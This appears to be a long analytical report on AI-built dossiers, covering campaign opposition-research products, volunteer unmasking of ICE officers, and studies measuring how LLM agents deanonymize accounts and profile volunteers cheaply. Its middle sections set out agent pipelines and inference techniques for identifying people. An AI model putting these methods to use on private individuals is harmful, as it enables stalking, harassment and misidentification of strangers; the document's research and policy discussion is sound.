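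### Sources that no broker owns

The main objection to this view is that an agent can work without data brokers. None of the four pages about the health officer came from a broker, and a deletion request through DROP would not remove them. The same is true of a school newsletter, or a photograph her sister posts from a birthday party that shows the house number.

Language models can read such material, which older tools mostly could not use, and Just Security notes that the models can sometimes identify a writer from content and style alone. The Delete Act also doesn't cover the person running the agent, such as an angry parent who compiles a file for his own use, because its definition of a broker requires a sale.

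Supporters of broker regulation can reasonably reply that a home address is the most dangerous item in most files, and that it is easier to buy one than to infer one from a birthday photograph. Broker profiles also give an agent a place to start. It can use the names of the health officer's relatives to find relevant posts, and her old addresses to rule out other women with the same name. Deleting the profile would make the rest of the search slower and more prone to error. Brokers also sell some information that does not appear in newsletters, such as months of location history from a phone.

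The reply is strongest for people who have kept their addresses offline and out of the public record, and weakest for someone like the health officer, whose routine is on the choir's website. Its strength also depends on how much agents rely on brokers. A researcher could test this by having an agent build files on consenting volunteers, getting brokers to delete the volunteers' data, and having the agent build the files again. If the second files were nearly as good as the first, cutting off brokers' data would protect people much less than supporters of that approach hope.

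## The view that true facts about powerful people should be easy to find

Campaign researchers, reporters and many free-speech scholars disagree with the two previous arguments, which treat the effort of finding a fact as worth preserving. They reply that this effort often protects people who are hiding something from voters. In 2022 George Santos won a seat in Congress on a largely invented biography. The college and the banks he listed had no record of him, but most voters learned this from the New York Times after the election.

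The law professor Eugene Volokh gave the best-known legal version of this argument in *Freedom of Speech and Information Privacy* (2000). He wrote that a right to control information about oneself is in effect a right to have the government stop other people from speaking. He also objected to letting judges decide which facts are of legitimate public concern, because people disagree about what matters and can weigh a fact for themselves.

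Researchers have a practical reason to distrust limits that depend on why someone wants a record. The Pennsylvania Democratic Party requested documents from the office of Stacy Garrity, the state treasurer and a Republican candidate for governor. The office refused, calling the request a "fishing expedition" that was "akin to political opposition research", oppofile reports. That description was probably fair, but any official could use the same one to keep records from an opponent.

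The rest of the case is that many people can't afford this research. Senate candidates can pay $20,000 for a background check, but a challenger for a county board usually can't, and a local newspaper with two reporters can't spare one for a month to do the work. The president of American Bridge 21st Century (2026), a Democratic research group, said that "facts work when people can find them and use them" when the group opened its files on 37 Republican candidates to the public.

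### The AI products sold to campaigns

Civly, a company founded in 2025 by a former Navy officer who also started an anti-Trump super PAC, sells the best-documented of these products. According to Civly's update log, *What's New* (2026), its research books draw on votes, campaign finance filings, federal court opinions, property records, nonprofit tax returns, pandemic business loans and lobbying registrations. They also cover social media, including Reddit posts and Instagram images. By April 2026 the company was collecting meeting minutes from more than 90 local governments, the kind of page that revealed the health officer's Tuesday schedule. Customers can choose a left-wing, right-wing, primary-challenge or neutral angle for the book.

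Civly's *Campaign Intelligence Starts Here* offers a book in 48 hours, starting at $5,000, and contrasts this with traditional firms that take weeks and charge over $30,000. Civly's *Helios Books* gives the traditional turnaround as three months. Both comparisons overstate the product's advantage, since the Wall Street Journal put a thorough human check at about $20,000 and several weeks. *Civly* (2026), on the software directory GetApp, lists the book at $7,500, more than Graham Platner's team paid people for a three-day memo. A language model's searches can cost a few dollars, so much of the price presumably pays for the person who checks the draft.

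Competitors make similar promises. The slogan of Akashic's *Dynamo* is "Know everything. About everyone." Higher Ground Labs, a Democratic venture fund that invested in RivalMind AI, describes dossiers on rivals and allies that update automatically as new material arrives.

| Product | Who can use it | Speed claimed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civly research book | Campaigns, political committees, nonprofits, consultants | 48 hours | $5,000 or $7,500 |
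| RivalMind AI | Democratic and progressive groups | Hundreds of pages in minutes | Access through a pilot program |
| Akashic Dynamo | Campaigns | Seconds | Unlimited research in a $799-a-month plan |
| American Bridge Research Books | Anyone | Hundreds of pages in seconds | Open to the public |

These figures come from the sellers, or in RivalMind's case from an investor, and none of these sources cites an outside test. GetApp had no user reviews of Civly in July 2026. Civly promises "no hallucinations" because a person verifies every source. That should catch many false items, but a reviewer can't check a record the software failed to collect. Imports of campaign finance data from five states had been failing unnoticed for weeks when the company repaired them in April 2026. It also restored four sections that had gone missing from its shorter books, including Reddit posts and meeting minutes.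 Human researchers miss things too, as the firm that vetted Platner did, but a customer who receives a polished book with a full bibliography may not suspect anything is missing.

Campaign workers seem aware of the risk. In a May 2026 survey of 68 of them by the newsletter Anchor Change, 65% used AI for research and 75% named inaccurate or misleading output as a top concern. Joe Pounder, a former research director of the Republican National Committee, expects AI to take over the rote work, but he writes in Campaigns and Elections' *From the War Room to AI* that it can't yet judge tone, intention or context as well as an experienced researcher. A compiler needs that judgment to avoid choosing nine genuine posts that misrepresent the other ten thousand.

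### What reporters can use

The same methods can help a newsroom watch people in office. CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom in California, runs Digital Democracy, a database that uses AI to make legislative hearings searchable alongside legislators' votes and donors. In 2024 its reporters used the data to show that Democratic legislators almost never vote "no". All of this material concerns what legislators do in office.

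The accuracy of AI models depends heavily on the task. In 2025 the investigative group Bellingcat asked 20 models where each of 25 travel photographs had been taken. Some of OpenAI's models did better than Google Lens, an image search tool that investigators already used. These models are more than a year old, so the result probably understates what current ones can do. But when the research company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on news topics to four leading chatbots, nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

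ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that no model it tested endorsed misleading election claims more than 4% of the time. The two results are compatible, since a chatbot can reject a false claim and still get a date wrong in its explanation. Neither test covered software that builds a file from official records and links each statement to its source. Still, the results suggest that a reporter who asks a chatbot about a candidate needs to check the answer.

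Chatbots may do worst on local races. States United's *AI and Elections* found that Wikipedia dominated the sources AI platforms cited when asked about candidates. Few school board candidates have a Wikipedia page, so a small newsroom would need a tool that reads minutes and filings directly.

### The naming of immigration officers

In June 2025 Dominick Skinner, an Irish activist living in the Netherlands, started ICE List, a website that names employees of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Many of the agency's officers had been making arrests in masks. Skinner told the Catalan newspaper Ara that the officers need to understand "that they will not act with impunity". Ara's *The activist who exposed US immigration agents* reports that some 200 volunteers work on the project.

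Ng's *AI is unmasking ICE officers. Can Washington do anything about it?* describes how volunteers identify masked officers. Software generates a guess at the officer's whole face from a video still, and volunteers run that image through face search. By Skinner's own estimate, about 60% of the results lead to the wrong person, so volunteers check each match another way before they publish a name. Nobody outside the project has reported how well that check works. If it fails, the site publicly misidentifies a stranger as an immigration officer, and the defense that the facts are true no longer applies. Techdirt's *Activists Are Using AI To 'Identify' ICE Officers*, by a writer who opposes police use of face recognition, makes much the same complaint about the activists.

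AI supplied only a small part of the list. In September 2025 the site had named more than 100 employees, and Skinner credited the unmasking work with identifying at least 20. In January 2026 he said that a whistleblower at the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, had leaked the identities of about 4,500 people. *'ICE List' doxxing site alleges DHS whistleblower leaked identities of 4,500 agents* (Putman, 2026) reports that about 2,500 of them worked in support roles. According to Migrant Insider, the site already had about 2,000 names, so the leak more than tripled its database.

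ICE says the masks are "for safety, not secrecy" and that such lists endanger officers and their families. *Man who doxed ICE attorney pleads guilty* (Short, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the agency cited a 1,300% rise in assaults and an 8,000% rise in death threats. An 8,000% rise means 81 times as many threats, which could be an increase from one to 81 or from 100 to 8,100. The percentages also don't separate the effect of publishing names from the effect of a much larger and angrier conflict over deportations.

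Two prosecutions show more clearly how officers have been harmed. In August 2025, three women followed an ICE officer home from work in Los Angeles and livestreamed the pursuit. According to the Justice Department's *Riverside and Colorado Women Found Guilty of Stalking ICE Officer*, they shouted to his neighbors that he worked for ICE, and one of them broadcast an address about 100 feet from his home. Masked people then gathered outside. The family later moved to another county, where their disabled three-year-old lost some of his benefits.

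In February 2026 a jury convicted two of the women of stalking and acquitted all three of conspiring to disclose the officer's personal information. Prosecutors had already dropped the charge of disclosing it. emptywheel's *Bill Essayli Has an Identity Crisis* (2026) explains that the law covers only the victim's own address, and the women had broadcast a neighbor's. CALÓ News reports that Gregory Nicolaysen, the lawyer for one of the convicted women, argued at the trial that the women thought they were following the officer to a raid. He also objected to calling a 90-minute event stalking, which he understands as repeated behavior.

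In the other case, a Santa Monica man posted an ICE lawyer's home address on Facebook in February 2025 and urged people to swat her. He had once lived in her mother's apartment building and, by the lawyer's account, had harassed the mother for years. A judge sentenced him to two years and three months in prison, according to *Judge Sentences Santa Monica Man to Prison for Doxxing ICE Lawyer* (2026).

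Neither prosecution depended on AI or on ICE List, which did not exist when the man wrote his post. The women found the house by driving behind the officer. These cases support ICE's claim that exposing an officer's home can do serious harm, but not its claim that publishing a name does.

Members of Congress have proposed opposite remedies. Senator Marsha Blackburn's Protecting Law Enforcement from Doxxing Act would make it a crime to publish a federal officer's name with intent to obstruct a criminal investigation. The VISIBLE Act, which Senator Gary Peters co-sponsored, would require immigration officers to identify themselves clearly. This requirement would remove much of the reason for unmasking them. Peters also has concerns about outside groups using face recognition.

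In July 2026, ICE's parent department signed a $15 million contract with ZeroFox, a company that monitors social media and the dark web for leaks. For *ICE Is Paying an AI Firm to Hide the Identities of Agents*, Loftus (2026) obtained a memo that presented the service to staff as a safeguard for them and their families but did not explain how it would work. One ICE official feared that the agency would use the service to find whistleblowers, and said, "It sounds like inside surveillance." The fear is plausible, because ICE List's biggest source was apparently an insider.

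### Public role and private life

Defenders of open research usually accept a public-role test, which allows publishing facts that bear on how a person uses or seeks public power and excludes the rest. The test would allow a police officer's name and conduct during an arrest, but not his home address. It would also allow the health officer's emails about closing the school, but not facts about her choir rehearsals.

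However, facts on one side of the line lead to facts on the other. Skinner says he publishes no addresses or contact details, but he concedes that a name is enough to find an officer's personal data. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Ng that people should be able to remove such data from the internet, while officers remain identifiable when doing their jobs. This is a good reply, but it makes the position depend on regulating data brokers. Removal would protect an officer less if his address was also in a property deed, because even California's Delete Act lets brokers keep that information.

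Some private facts also bear on public office. A researcher may need a candidate's address to check whether he lives in the district he wants to represent. The campaign can then publish the finding without the address, which meets David Douglas's condition of disclosing no more than necessary. The relevance of a candidate's marriage is harder to judge. Reporters revealed that Platner had sent sexually explicit texts to other women while married, and voters disagree about whether that has anything to do with being a senator. Volokh would let them decide. But if every reader may decide what is relevant, there is no principled reason to withhold the choir schedule either, so his argument undermines the test that makes this view attractive.

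It is also unclear who counts as powerful. An officer who arrests people has obvious power over them, but many of the people in the January leak worked in support roles. Campaign donors are another doubtful case, since someone who gives $50 to a candidate has not sought power over anyone. Ash Center's *AI on the Ballot* reports that DonorAtlas, a fundraising product, has 20 million donor profiles. A co-founder joked in the report that "we're using it for the right purpose, so it's fine". Civly's update log describes a tool that writes dossiers on hundreds of donors at a time, including their personality traits, and other tools that find donors' phone numbers and mailing addresses.

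Even for candidates, the commercial products go well beyond public conduct. Civly scores people's personalities based on their social media posts and checks whether they appear in known data breaches. oppofile reports that the company can also search the client database that hackers stole in 2015 from Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. An entry in that database may be accurate, but it was never a public record.

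The public-role test is a better guide to publishing information than to compiling it. An editor can apply the test before publication, and CalMatters shows that a newsroom can choose material that passes it easily. The test is harder to apply during a search, because an agent usually has to read a page before it can tell whether the page concerns someone's public role, and by then the information may already be in the file.

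### Who benefits from cheaper research

A lower price for opposition research helps poor campaigns most, relative to their budgets. Suppose a challenger for a state legislature has a budget of $50,000 and the incumbent has $2 million. A $20,000 opposition research file would take 40% of the challenger's budget and 1% of the incumbent's. At $5,000, the shares fall to 10% and 0.25%, so the challenger can now afford a file that was always within the incumbent's budget. In *AI and the Future of American Politics*, published on Schneier on Security, security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders expect AI in general to make the biggest difference to challengers in safe seats.

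The incumbent can also use the lower price to order files on four possible challengers instead of one. Those files may do more harm to newcomers, because rivals and reporters have already examined a long-serving politician, while nobody may have read a newcomer's old posts carefully. Who benefits also depends on skill. DonorAtlas's co-founder said that his product most benefits people who are already good at fundraising.

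Neither party has a clear advantage. Higher Ground Labs has put more than $50 million into Democratic technology, while Schneier and Sanders found only one investment since 2022 by its Republican counterpart, Startup Caucus, for $50,000. But in a survey reported in Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), 64% of Republican consultants used AI daily, compared with 49% of Democratic consultants.

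The contest over immigration officers is far less equal. 404 Media's *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* describes an app that lets an ICE officer point a phone at someone's face and see a name, a date of birth and whether a judge has ordered the person deported. The officer can then make an arrest. Skinner's volunteers work from video stills, and when they get a name right, they can only publish it. ICE can also visit its critics. AP's *ICE sent officers to a man's home over an email* (2026) reports that a man in upstate New York sued the agency for sending officers to his house to warn him about an email he had written to its former head.

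Defenders of open research reply that this inequality is a reason not to restrict the public's tools, because police and intelligence agencies will keep theirs whatever the law says about activists. Blackburn's spokesperson told Ng that the senator opposes the public's use of face recognition to identify ICE officials but supports its use by police. Under a ban on those terms, officers could still use face recognition to identify members of the public, who could not use it to identify them.

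They can also argue that a public file is fairer than a secret one. American Bridge's search tool links its summaries to the original sources, so a candidate can point out what the researchers left out. Such a reply works for people with a press office and an audience. The health officer has neither, and whoever left the note in her mailbox published nothing she could answer.

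## How an AI agent turns public traces into a dossier

Whoever left the note in the health officer's mailbox had to find four web pages and notice that they were all about the same woman. An LLM agent can do both. It starts from a few known facts, searches, works out which results are about the right person, infers what the pages don't state, checks its findings and writes them up. It usually repeats the middle steps many times, because each new fact gives it something else to search for.

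### Starting facts and search

The agent in *Profiling for Pennies* started with a person's full name and main employer or university. An anonymous account has no name to search for, so Lermen and his colleagues had a model condense the account's posts into a description of the writer. Keyword search works poorly with a description because the page that names the person may contain none of the same words, but an LLM can turn the description into many different queries.

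Each query returns links with short extracts. In *Profiling for Pennies*, a model scored every extract on whether it concerned the target, whether it added anything new and whether the page looked likely to lead to more information. The agent read only the promising pages in full and followed the links on them. After each round, a model reviewed the facts collected so far and suggested where to look next, a step that an ordinary search engine leaves to the user. If the agent had learned that someone studied computer science, for example, it might look for code they had published.

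A model may have memorized some facts about a person during training. *Profiling for Pennies* found that without web access, no model got more than 7% of its facts right. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) got a different result with newer models. Wen and Li had a model write 822 fictional interviews, each based on public facts about a real person who had answered questions on Reddit under their own name. They then asked other models to name each person. Three open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, identified between 15% and 28% of the people from memory. These people had publicized themselves, which probably made them easier to recall than the young scholars and other volunteers in the earlier study.

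With web search, the best models named about 48% of the interviewees. The agents mostly struggled to find the right page. When a person's name appeared in the search results, the agents identified them 91% of the time, but even the most successful agent found the name for only 53% of the interviews. Being hard to find with a search engine therefore still gives people some protection. The health officer is safer if no search engine has indexed the concert programme, unless the agent reaches it through a link on the choir's website.

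### Matching records to one person

Suppose the angry parent finds an anonymous forum post defending the school closure and wonders whether the health officer wrote it. The author seems to sing in a choir, work in public health and hold a degree in epidemiology. The county has 89,000 residents. Say that 1 in 100 of them sings in a choir, 1 in 200 works in public health and 1 in 500 has such a degree (all three shares are invented). If the traits are independent, the number of residents who share all three by chance is

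89,000 × 1/100 × 1/200 × 1/500 ≈ 0.009.

The choir clue narrows the candidates to 890 people, the public health clue to four or five of those, and the degree clue to almost nobody. If the health officer fits all three, the parent can be fairly sure he has found the author.

But the traits aren't independent, because people who work in public health are much more likely than their neighbors to have studied epidemiology. Suppose one in five of the county's 445 public health workers has the degree. Then 89 people match both clues, compared with about one in the first calculation. With the choir added, the expected number of matches is 0.89, a hundred times the original figure. There is a better than even chance that somebody else in the county fits as well, so the parent may be about to expose the wrong woman.

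Both calculations also assume that the author lives in the county. If an epidemiologist in another state wrote the post, the author isn't among the candidates, so any match is false.

*Social-HUMINT* (Casoria and Romano, 2026) found that existing tools for analyzing social media produced many false matches and left analysts to combine the fragments by hand. An LLM doesn't need a shared identifier, because it can find clues in ordinary prose, such as a complaint about a sore throat before a concert. It can also recognize that "works in public health" and "studied epidemiology" are nearly the same clue. But it may not account enough for this overlap, and a long list of shared traits can look more convincing than it is.

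### Facts that no page states

Language models could infer personal details from text before they could search the web. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that models could infer traits such as location, occupation and income from Reddit users' posts, with accuracy that Lermen and his colleagues describe as high. Staab's study did not try to name the writers, which takes the further step of identity resolution.

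*Profiling for Pennies* sorts the facts an agent can find into three tiers by how much reasoning they require. The top tier contains facts stated outright, such as an email address on a staff page, that a keyword search can find.

The middle tier contains facts inferred from one text. In an example from Staab's work, a blogger complains about waiting to make a hook turn and about the price of "34d", and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. A model can infer that the writer is a woman of 45 to 50 in Melbourne, because drivers there make hook turns (right turns from the left lane), 34D is a bra size, and the series first aired in 1990. Each step is only probable, since the writer might have been shopping for somebody else or watching a rerun.

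The deepest tier contains facts that emerge only when several sources are combined, such as the health officer's Tuesday routine. *Profiling for Pennies* gives the example of a student who posts an acceptance email for a first paper at a named conference, with personal details covered up. In another post, the student praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the student's city, which has only one university. The conference publishes a list of accepted papers with their authors and universities. An agent can combine these details to name the student.

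The study's researchers asked 60 people how invasive each tier was, and they rated the deepest tier the most invasive. But they disagreed widely about whether investigating public information invaded privacy at all. Many apparently objected more to what the search produced than to the search itself.

Paleka and colleagues used an agent to profile volunteers. It worked out one volunteer's street and house number from the abbreviation in a family email domain. "I don't think this is recorded anywhere on the internet," the volunteer commented. The agent also found that the dates of another volunteer's two relationships overlapped, which revealed an affair the volunteer had thought well hidden.

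Removing names from a text does little to stop this kind of reasoning. Wen and Li took 143 interviews that at least one model had already identified and used standard software to blank out the named people, places and organizations. At least one model could still identify 85.3% of the interviews. A job description, a project and a span of years can together identify one person.

### Checking and writing the file

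Public pages are often out of date or contradict each other, and a search engine will list a person's old and new employers side by side. The agent in *Profiling for Pennies* kept a running list of facts and compared every new page with it. A model then decided whether to add a fact, replace an old one with a newer one, or delete one that the new page disproved.

This kind of checking can fail in a way that endangers bystanders. When Wen and Li replaced true details in the interviews with plausible false ones, the models' average accuracy fell from 75% to 34%. Several models identified the contradictions, attributed them to transcription errors and kept their original candidate. This was correct here because the researchers had planted the errors, but a model that discounts contradictions in the same way after picking the wrong person will build a file on a stranger.

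One remedy is to ask the model how sure it is. For six of the agents that Wen and Li tested, 18% to 45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of the names labeled as high or very high confidence. But the labels don't mean the same thing for every model. Names that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled "high" confidence were correct only 44% of the time, compared with 97% for "very high". Someone who switches models could therefore start accusing the wrong people without changing anything else.

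The agent then turns its scattered notes into a fluently written file, which might include the sentence "She rehearses at the church hall every Tuesday from seven to nine." This reads like an entry in an official record, but it depends on a matching name and a guess about what a "standing commitment" means. An agent can attach a source to each statement, as Casoria and Romano designed theirs to do. A campaign's lawyer will want those sources, but a harasser has little reason to keep them.

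Another program may also use the file. In *Profiling for Pennies*, 30 volunteers blindly compared job suggestions, product recommendations and post titles. Versions based on the agent's profiles won between 70% and 97% of the votes against versions based on less information. Casoria and Romano's system predicted better than chance how people would rank personalized messages. A criminal could use the same information to write a fraudulent email.

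### Matching accounts at scale

In a February 2026 paper, Lermen and his colleagues reported the most detailed tests of identity resolution. In one kind of experiment, an agent searched the open web for the person behind a profile. In the other, software chose a match from a fixed pool of candidates.

The open-web experiment covered 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave the agent a summary of what was left. It identified 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and made no guess for nearly all the others. It thus found 67% of the true matches (recall), and 90% of the matches it made were right (precision). The agent cost between $1 and $4 per profile. It did less well on two small groups from Reddit, identifying 13 of 25 academics and 9 of 36 people who had asked for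 career advice.

The fixed-pool method has four steps:

1. **Extract.** A model reads each user's posts and summarizes the identifying details, such as a city, a profession or an unusual hobby.
2. **Search.** Software converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. Comparing these lists is fast, so the software can quickly reduce a large pool to a shortlist.
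3. **Reason.** A model reads the shortlist and picks the most likely match. In some of the experiments, a stronger model then checks the choice.
4. **Calibrate.** The software ranks the proposed matches by confidence and keeps only those above a threshold. A higher threshold makes the remaining matches more reliable but finds fewer people.

The researchers tried this on three datasets. They matched 987 LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, and matched Reddit users' comments in a large film forum to their comments in smaller ones. They also split individual Reddit accounts' histories in two, discarded a year of comments from the middle, and tried to match the earlier half to the later one.

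For comparison, the researchers adapted a method that Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov published in 2008. Their method linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews by looking for films that appeared in both and giving more weight to obscure ones.

| Experiment | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Older method at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | About 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
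| Reddit users across film forums | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Earlier and later halves of a Reddit account | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |

The older method did badly partly because it had less information. In the experiment with split accounts, it used only the forums a person had posted in, while the language models read the comments. Stopping the new method after its search step gives a fairer test of what reasoning adds. In the LinkedIn experiment, search alone found 4.4% of the matches at 99% precision, about a tenth of what the full method found. Most of the gain at that precision therefore came from having a model read and compare the shortlisted candidates.

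The open-web agent and the split-account experiment both had a recall of about 67% at 90% precision, but these results measure different things, and the price of $1 to $4 applies only to the agent. The 45.1% in the table is uncertain because a passage on pool size gives 33.0% for what appears to be the same pool and precision.

In the film experiment, the results depended heavily on what people had posted. The software could use only opinions about films, and nearly half the users had mentioned just one film in both places. At 90% precision, it found 3.1% of those users, compared with 48.1% of the users who had mentioned ten or more. Pool size made less difference. In the LinkedIn experiment, each tenfold increase in the number of candidates reduced recall by about nine percentage points. If that trend continued, the method would still find about 45% of the matches in a pool of a million.

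### How the researchers knew the right answers

Scoring these experiments requires knowing who is behind each account, and people who are hiding don't reveal that. Lermen and his colleagues therefore used people who had linked their own accounts, or they split one account into two profiles. Both choices probably make matching easier. Someone who links to a LinkedIn page isn't being careful about anonymity, and two halves of one account are likely to resemble each other more than a person's public account resembles a secret one. The models may also have seen some of the forum posts in training.

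The researchers accept that their recall figures may be too high for these reasons. They argue that the rate of false guesses should carry over to the real world, since they see no reason why a cautious system would make more mistakes on ordinary profiles. Even if that is right, precision also depends on how many of the accounts have a match in the pool, and in the experiments in the table, all of them did.

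The share of identifications that are right depends on how many accounts have a match in the pool. Suppose the software correctly identifies half of the accounts that have a match, and names a wrong person for 2% of all accounts, whether or not they have a match. If every account has a match, about 96% of its identifications are right. If one in ten does, 71% are right, and if one in a hundred does, only 20% are.

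Lermen and his colleagues studied this problem using split Reddit accounts and simpler versions of their method. They report that the method could still find at least 9% of the true matches at 90% precision, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. That result is fragile because they estimated the rate of false guesses from about 5,000 accounts that had no match. With true matches so rare, a single wrong guess among those 5,000 would have reduced the estimated precision to about 4%, so the software must have made none at the strictest threshold. But it could easily make no mistakes on 5,000 accounts if its true error rate were one in 10,000, and at that rate more than nine in ten of its identifications would be wrong.

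Two teams tried to identify the people in 1,250 interviews about using AI at work, which Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. Their attempts are the closest thing to a test on people who expected anonymity. Lermen and his colleagues gave their open-web agent the transcripts of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and it appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly. Wen and Li examined all 1,250 interviews, most of them with non-scientists, and found 43 matches (3.4%) that survived several rounds of checking. Neither team could be certain its matches were correct.

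That is far below the 67% for Hacker News users. Wen and Li used a small model for at least part of this work, so a stronger one might find more people. Scientists are unusually easy to trace, because a description of their research can lead to a published paper with their name on it. But someone who has posted under the same pseudonym for ten years has given an agent much more to read than a single interview does.

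## How much cheaper and how accurate AI-built dossiers are

An agent can identify the owner of an anonymous account for $1 to $4, but a dossier has to answer many more questions about a person. Paleka and colleagues measured the cost of this larger task in two experiments. In one, their agent competed with private investigators to answer a fixed list of questions. In the other, it wrote full dossiers on volunteers, who then judged the dossiers.

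### Three investigators and 88 questions

Antipov (2026) describes the competition in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, an article for the Russian security site SecurityLab. The researchers hired three professional investigators at an average of $72 an hour and set 88 questions about seven volunteers. The questions covered family ties, romantic relationships, where the volunteers lived and other personal details. The investigators could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services.

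The investigators spent about four hours on each volunteer and answered 55% of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16, about an eighteenth of the price. At an average cost of $70, it answered 78% correctly. With between 12 and 13 questions per volunteer, these figures imply the following cost for each correct answer.

| | Cost per volunteer | Correct answers | Cost per correct answer |
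|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | $284 | 55% | about $41 |
| Agent, small budget | $16 | 55% | about $2.30 |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% | about $7.10 |

The agent's answers became more expensive as it went on. The extra $54 bought about three more correct answers per volunteer, at nearly $19 each, which is eight times the cost of the earlier answers but less than half the investigators' average. The agent also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could.

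The result is more impressive because the investigators had AI tools too, and a professional with a chatbot still cost far more than an agent working alone. But the rules kept the investigators from interviewing witnesses, visiting places or using some offline sources. An investigator may learn things from a ten-minute talk with a neighbor that four hours of searching would not reveal.

The ratio of 18 could also easily change with a different group of volunteers. Only seven people took part as targets, so one unusually exposed person could shift the scores noticeably. If the investigators had scored 65% for the same money, the agent would have needed roughly $40 to match them, since each extra percentage point between 55% and 78% cost an average of $2.35. The ratio would then have dropped to about seven, though the agent would still be much cheaper at this kind of desk work.

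The $16 doesn't include the cost of building the agent. According to 爱范儿, the researchers withheld its design because of the risk of misuse, so anyone who wants to repeat the result has to build their own. That is a serious obstacle for one angry parent, but an intelligence service could spread the expense over thousands of files.

### What a $100 dossier contained

In the larger experiment, the agent wrote dossiers on about 140 volunteers. For each, it started with a name and enough detail to distinguish the person from others who share it. The average dossier had about 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100.

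The agent searched social media, public registers, websites and photographs. It could also query commercial databases, including services that search data from past leaks. Paleka and colleagues describe all of these as sources that anyone can query online. That category is broader than public records, since it includes leaked customer lists that anyone can pay to search but that the people listed never agreed to release. Because the agent could use commercial data, its overall performance can't show how much weaker the files would be if regulators cut off data brokers.

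Eighty-nine of the volunteers read their whole file and completed a questionnaire. On average, they rated the files 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy. About 80% saw at least one fact they considered extremely hard to find, and the median number of surprising findings was 11. One file mentioned a relative in a psychiatric institution. Another described how a volunteer's father had disappeared years earlier, which the volunteer said most of his friends didn't know.

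Twenty-seven percent of the participants thought the information could seriously harm them or people close to them. When asked about requests for such profiles, 42% said AI assistants should usually refuse and 14% said they should usually help.

The volunteers also estimated how long a person would need to produce a comparable file. Their median answer was 30 hours, and 12% doubted that a professional could do it at all. At the investigators' rate, 30 hours would cost about $2,200, or 22 times the price of the dossier. This multiple is close to the 18 based on the investigators' real hours, but it is much weaker evidence because the volunteers were guessing about a job that few of them are likely to have done.

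Everyone in the study had agreed to be investigated, which could bias the results in either direction. People hiding something serious are unlikely to volunteer, so the agent might find damaging secrets more often in the general population. People who carefully stay off the internet are also unlikely to volunteer, and the agent would presumably find less about them. The roughly 50 volunteers who didn't complete the questionnaire may also have felt differently about their files than the 89 who did.

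### Mostly true files with a few false claims

The volunteers' rating of 8.2 was an overall impression, not a measure of how many claims were true. Antipov reports that a detailed check of 20 files found about 3% of the claims false and another 2% that could not be confirmed or refuted.

Even so, about 97% of the participants found at least one error. The two figures are compatible because the files were long. If each claim has an independent 3% chance of being false, a file with 115 claims has a 97% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.97^115 ≈ 0.97). A 12,800-word dossier probably contains more than 115 claims.

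One volunteer's family had set up a Facebook page for its cat, and the agent mistook the cat for the volunteer's sister. In another file, it wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating professional achievements, which the volunteer said could ruin someone's career. 爱范儿 reports that 13% of the false claims participants assessed seemed capable of doing serious harm.

An unchecked AI dossier is therefore rarely accurate throughout, and the health officer could probably refute something in hers. But that might not help her much, because a reader who has confirmed her street and her choir has some reason to believe the rest of the dossier too.

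Planting false details gave little protection in a test with one volunteer. The researchers arranged for a paper's acknowledgments to thank an invented girlfriend, changed a birth year and hometown on a social platform, and slightly altered internship dates on LinkedIn. The agent compared these details with other sources and noted in its dossier that the volunteer seemed to be deliberately obscuring the record. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, increasing the agent's spending by just 5%.

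Wen and Li misled their models far more successfully with false details, but they altered an interview that was the models' main source of clues, whereas the volunteer's decoys appeared alongside years of genuine records. Bolder lies might work better, although someone who plants enough of them to mislead an agent will probably mislead employers and friends too.

### Why another agent cost less than $3

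*Profiling for Pennies* reported a much lower price in May 2026. It summarized its agent, IcebergExplorer, as achieving more than 90% accuracy within ten minutes for under $3. In the detailed results, those figures come from different models. The price is for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took about 21 minutes per person, while the runs that took under ten minutes with more than 90% accuracy used OpenAI's models.

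The study had two groups of 30 people, all of whom consented. People in the first group had each been first author on a paper at a computer science conference. The researchers chose them because scholars have a lot of reliable information online, and checked the agent's findings about them. The second group were volunteers of various ages and occupations, who checked the findings about themselves.

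| Who searched | Whom they searched for | Facts per person | Share correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scholars | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4o | Scholars | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | Scholars | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Human experts | Scholars | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | Volunteers | 68 | 92% | 6 minutes |

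All three models are old, so a current one would probably do better. Oddly, GPT-4.1 was more accurate on the volunteers than on the scholars, who should have been easier targets. This may be because the volunteers judged facts about themselves more generously than the researchers judged facts about strangers.

For one participant, the agent inferred a weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough income from the locations attached to posts about cafés and restaurants. The participant confirmed all of it and was shocked. Three-quarters of the volunteers discovered information that someone had published without their consent. *Profiling for Pennies* contrasts this range of findings with earlier work on automated profiling, which had identified basic details such as names and email addresses.

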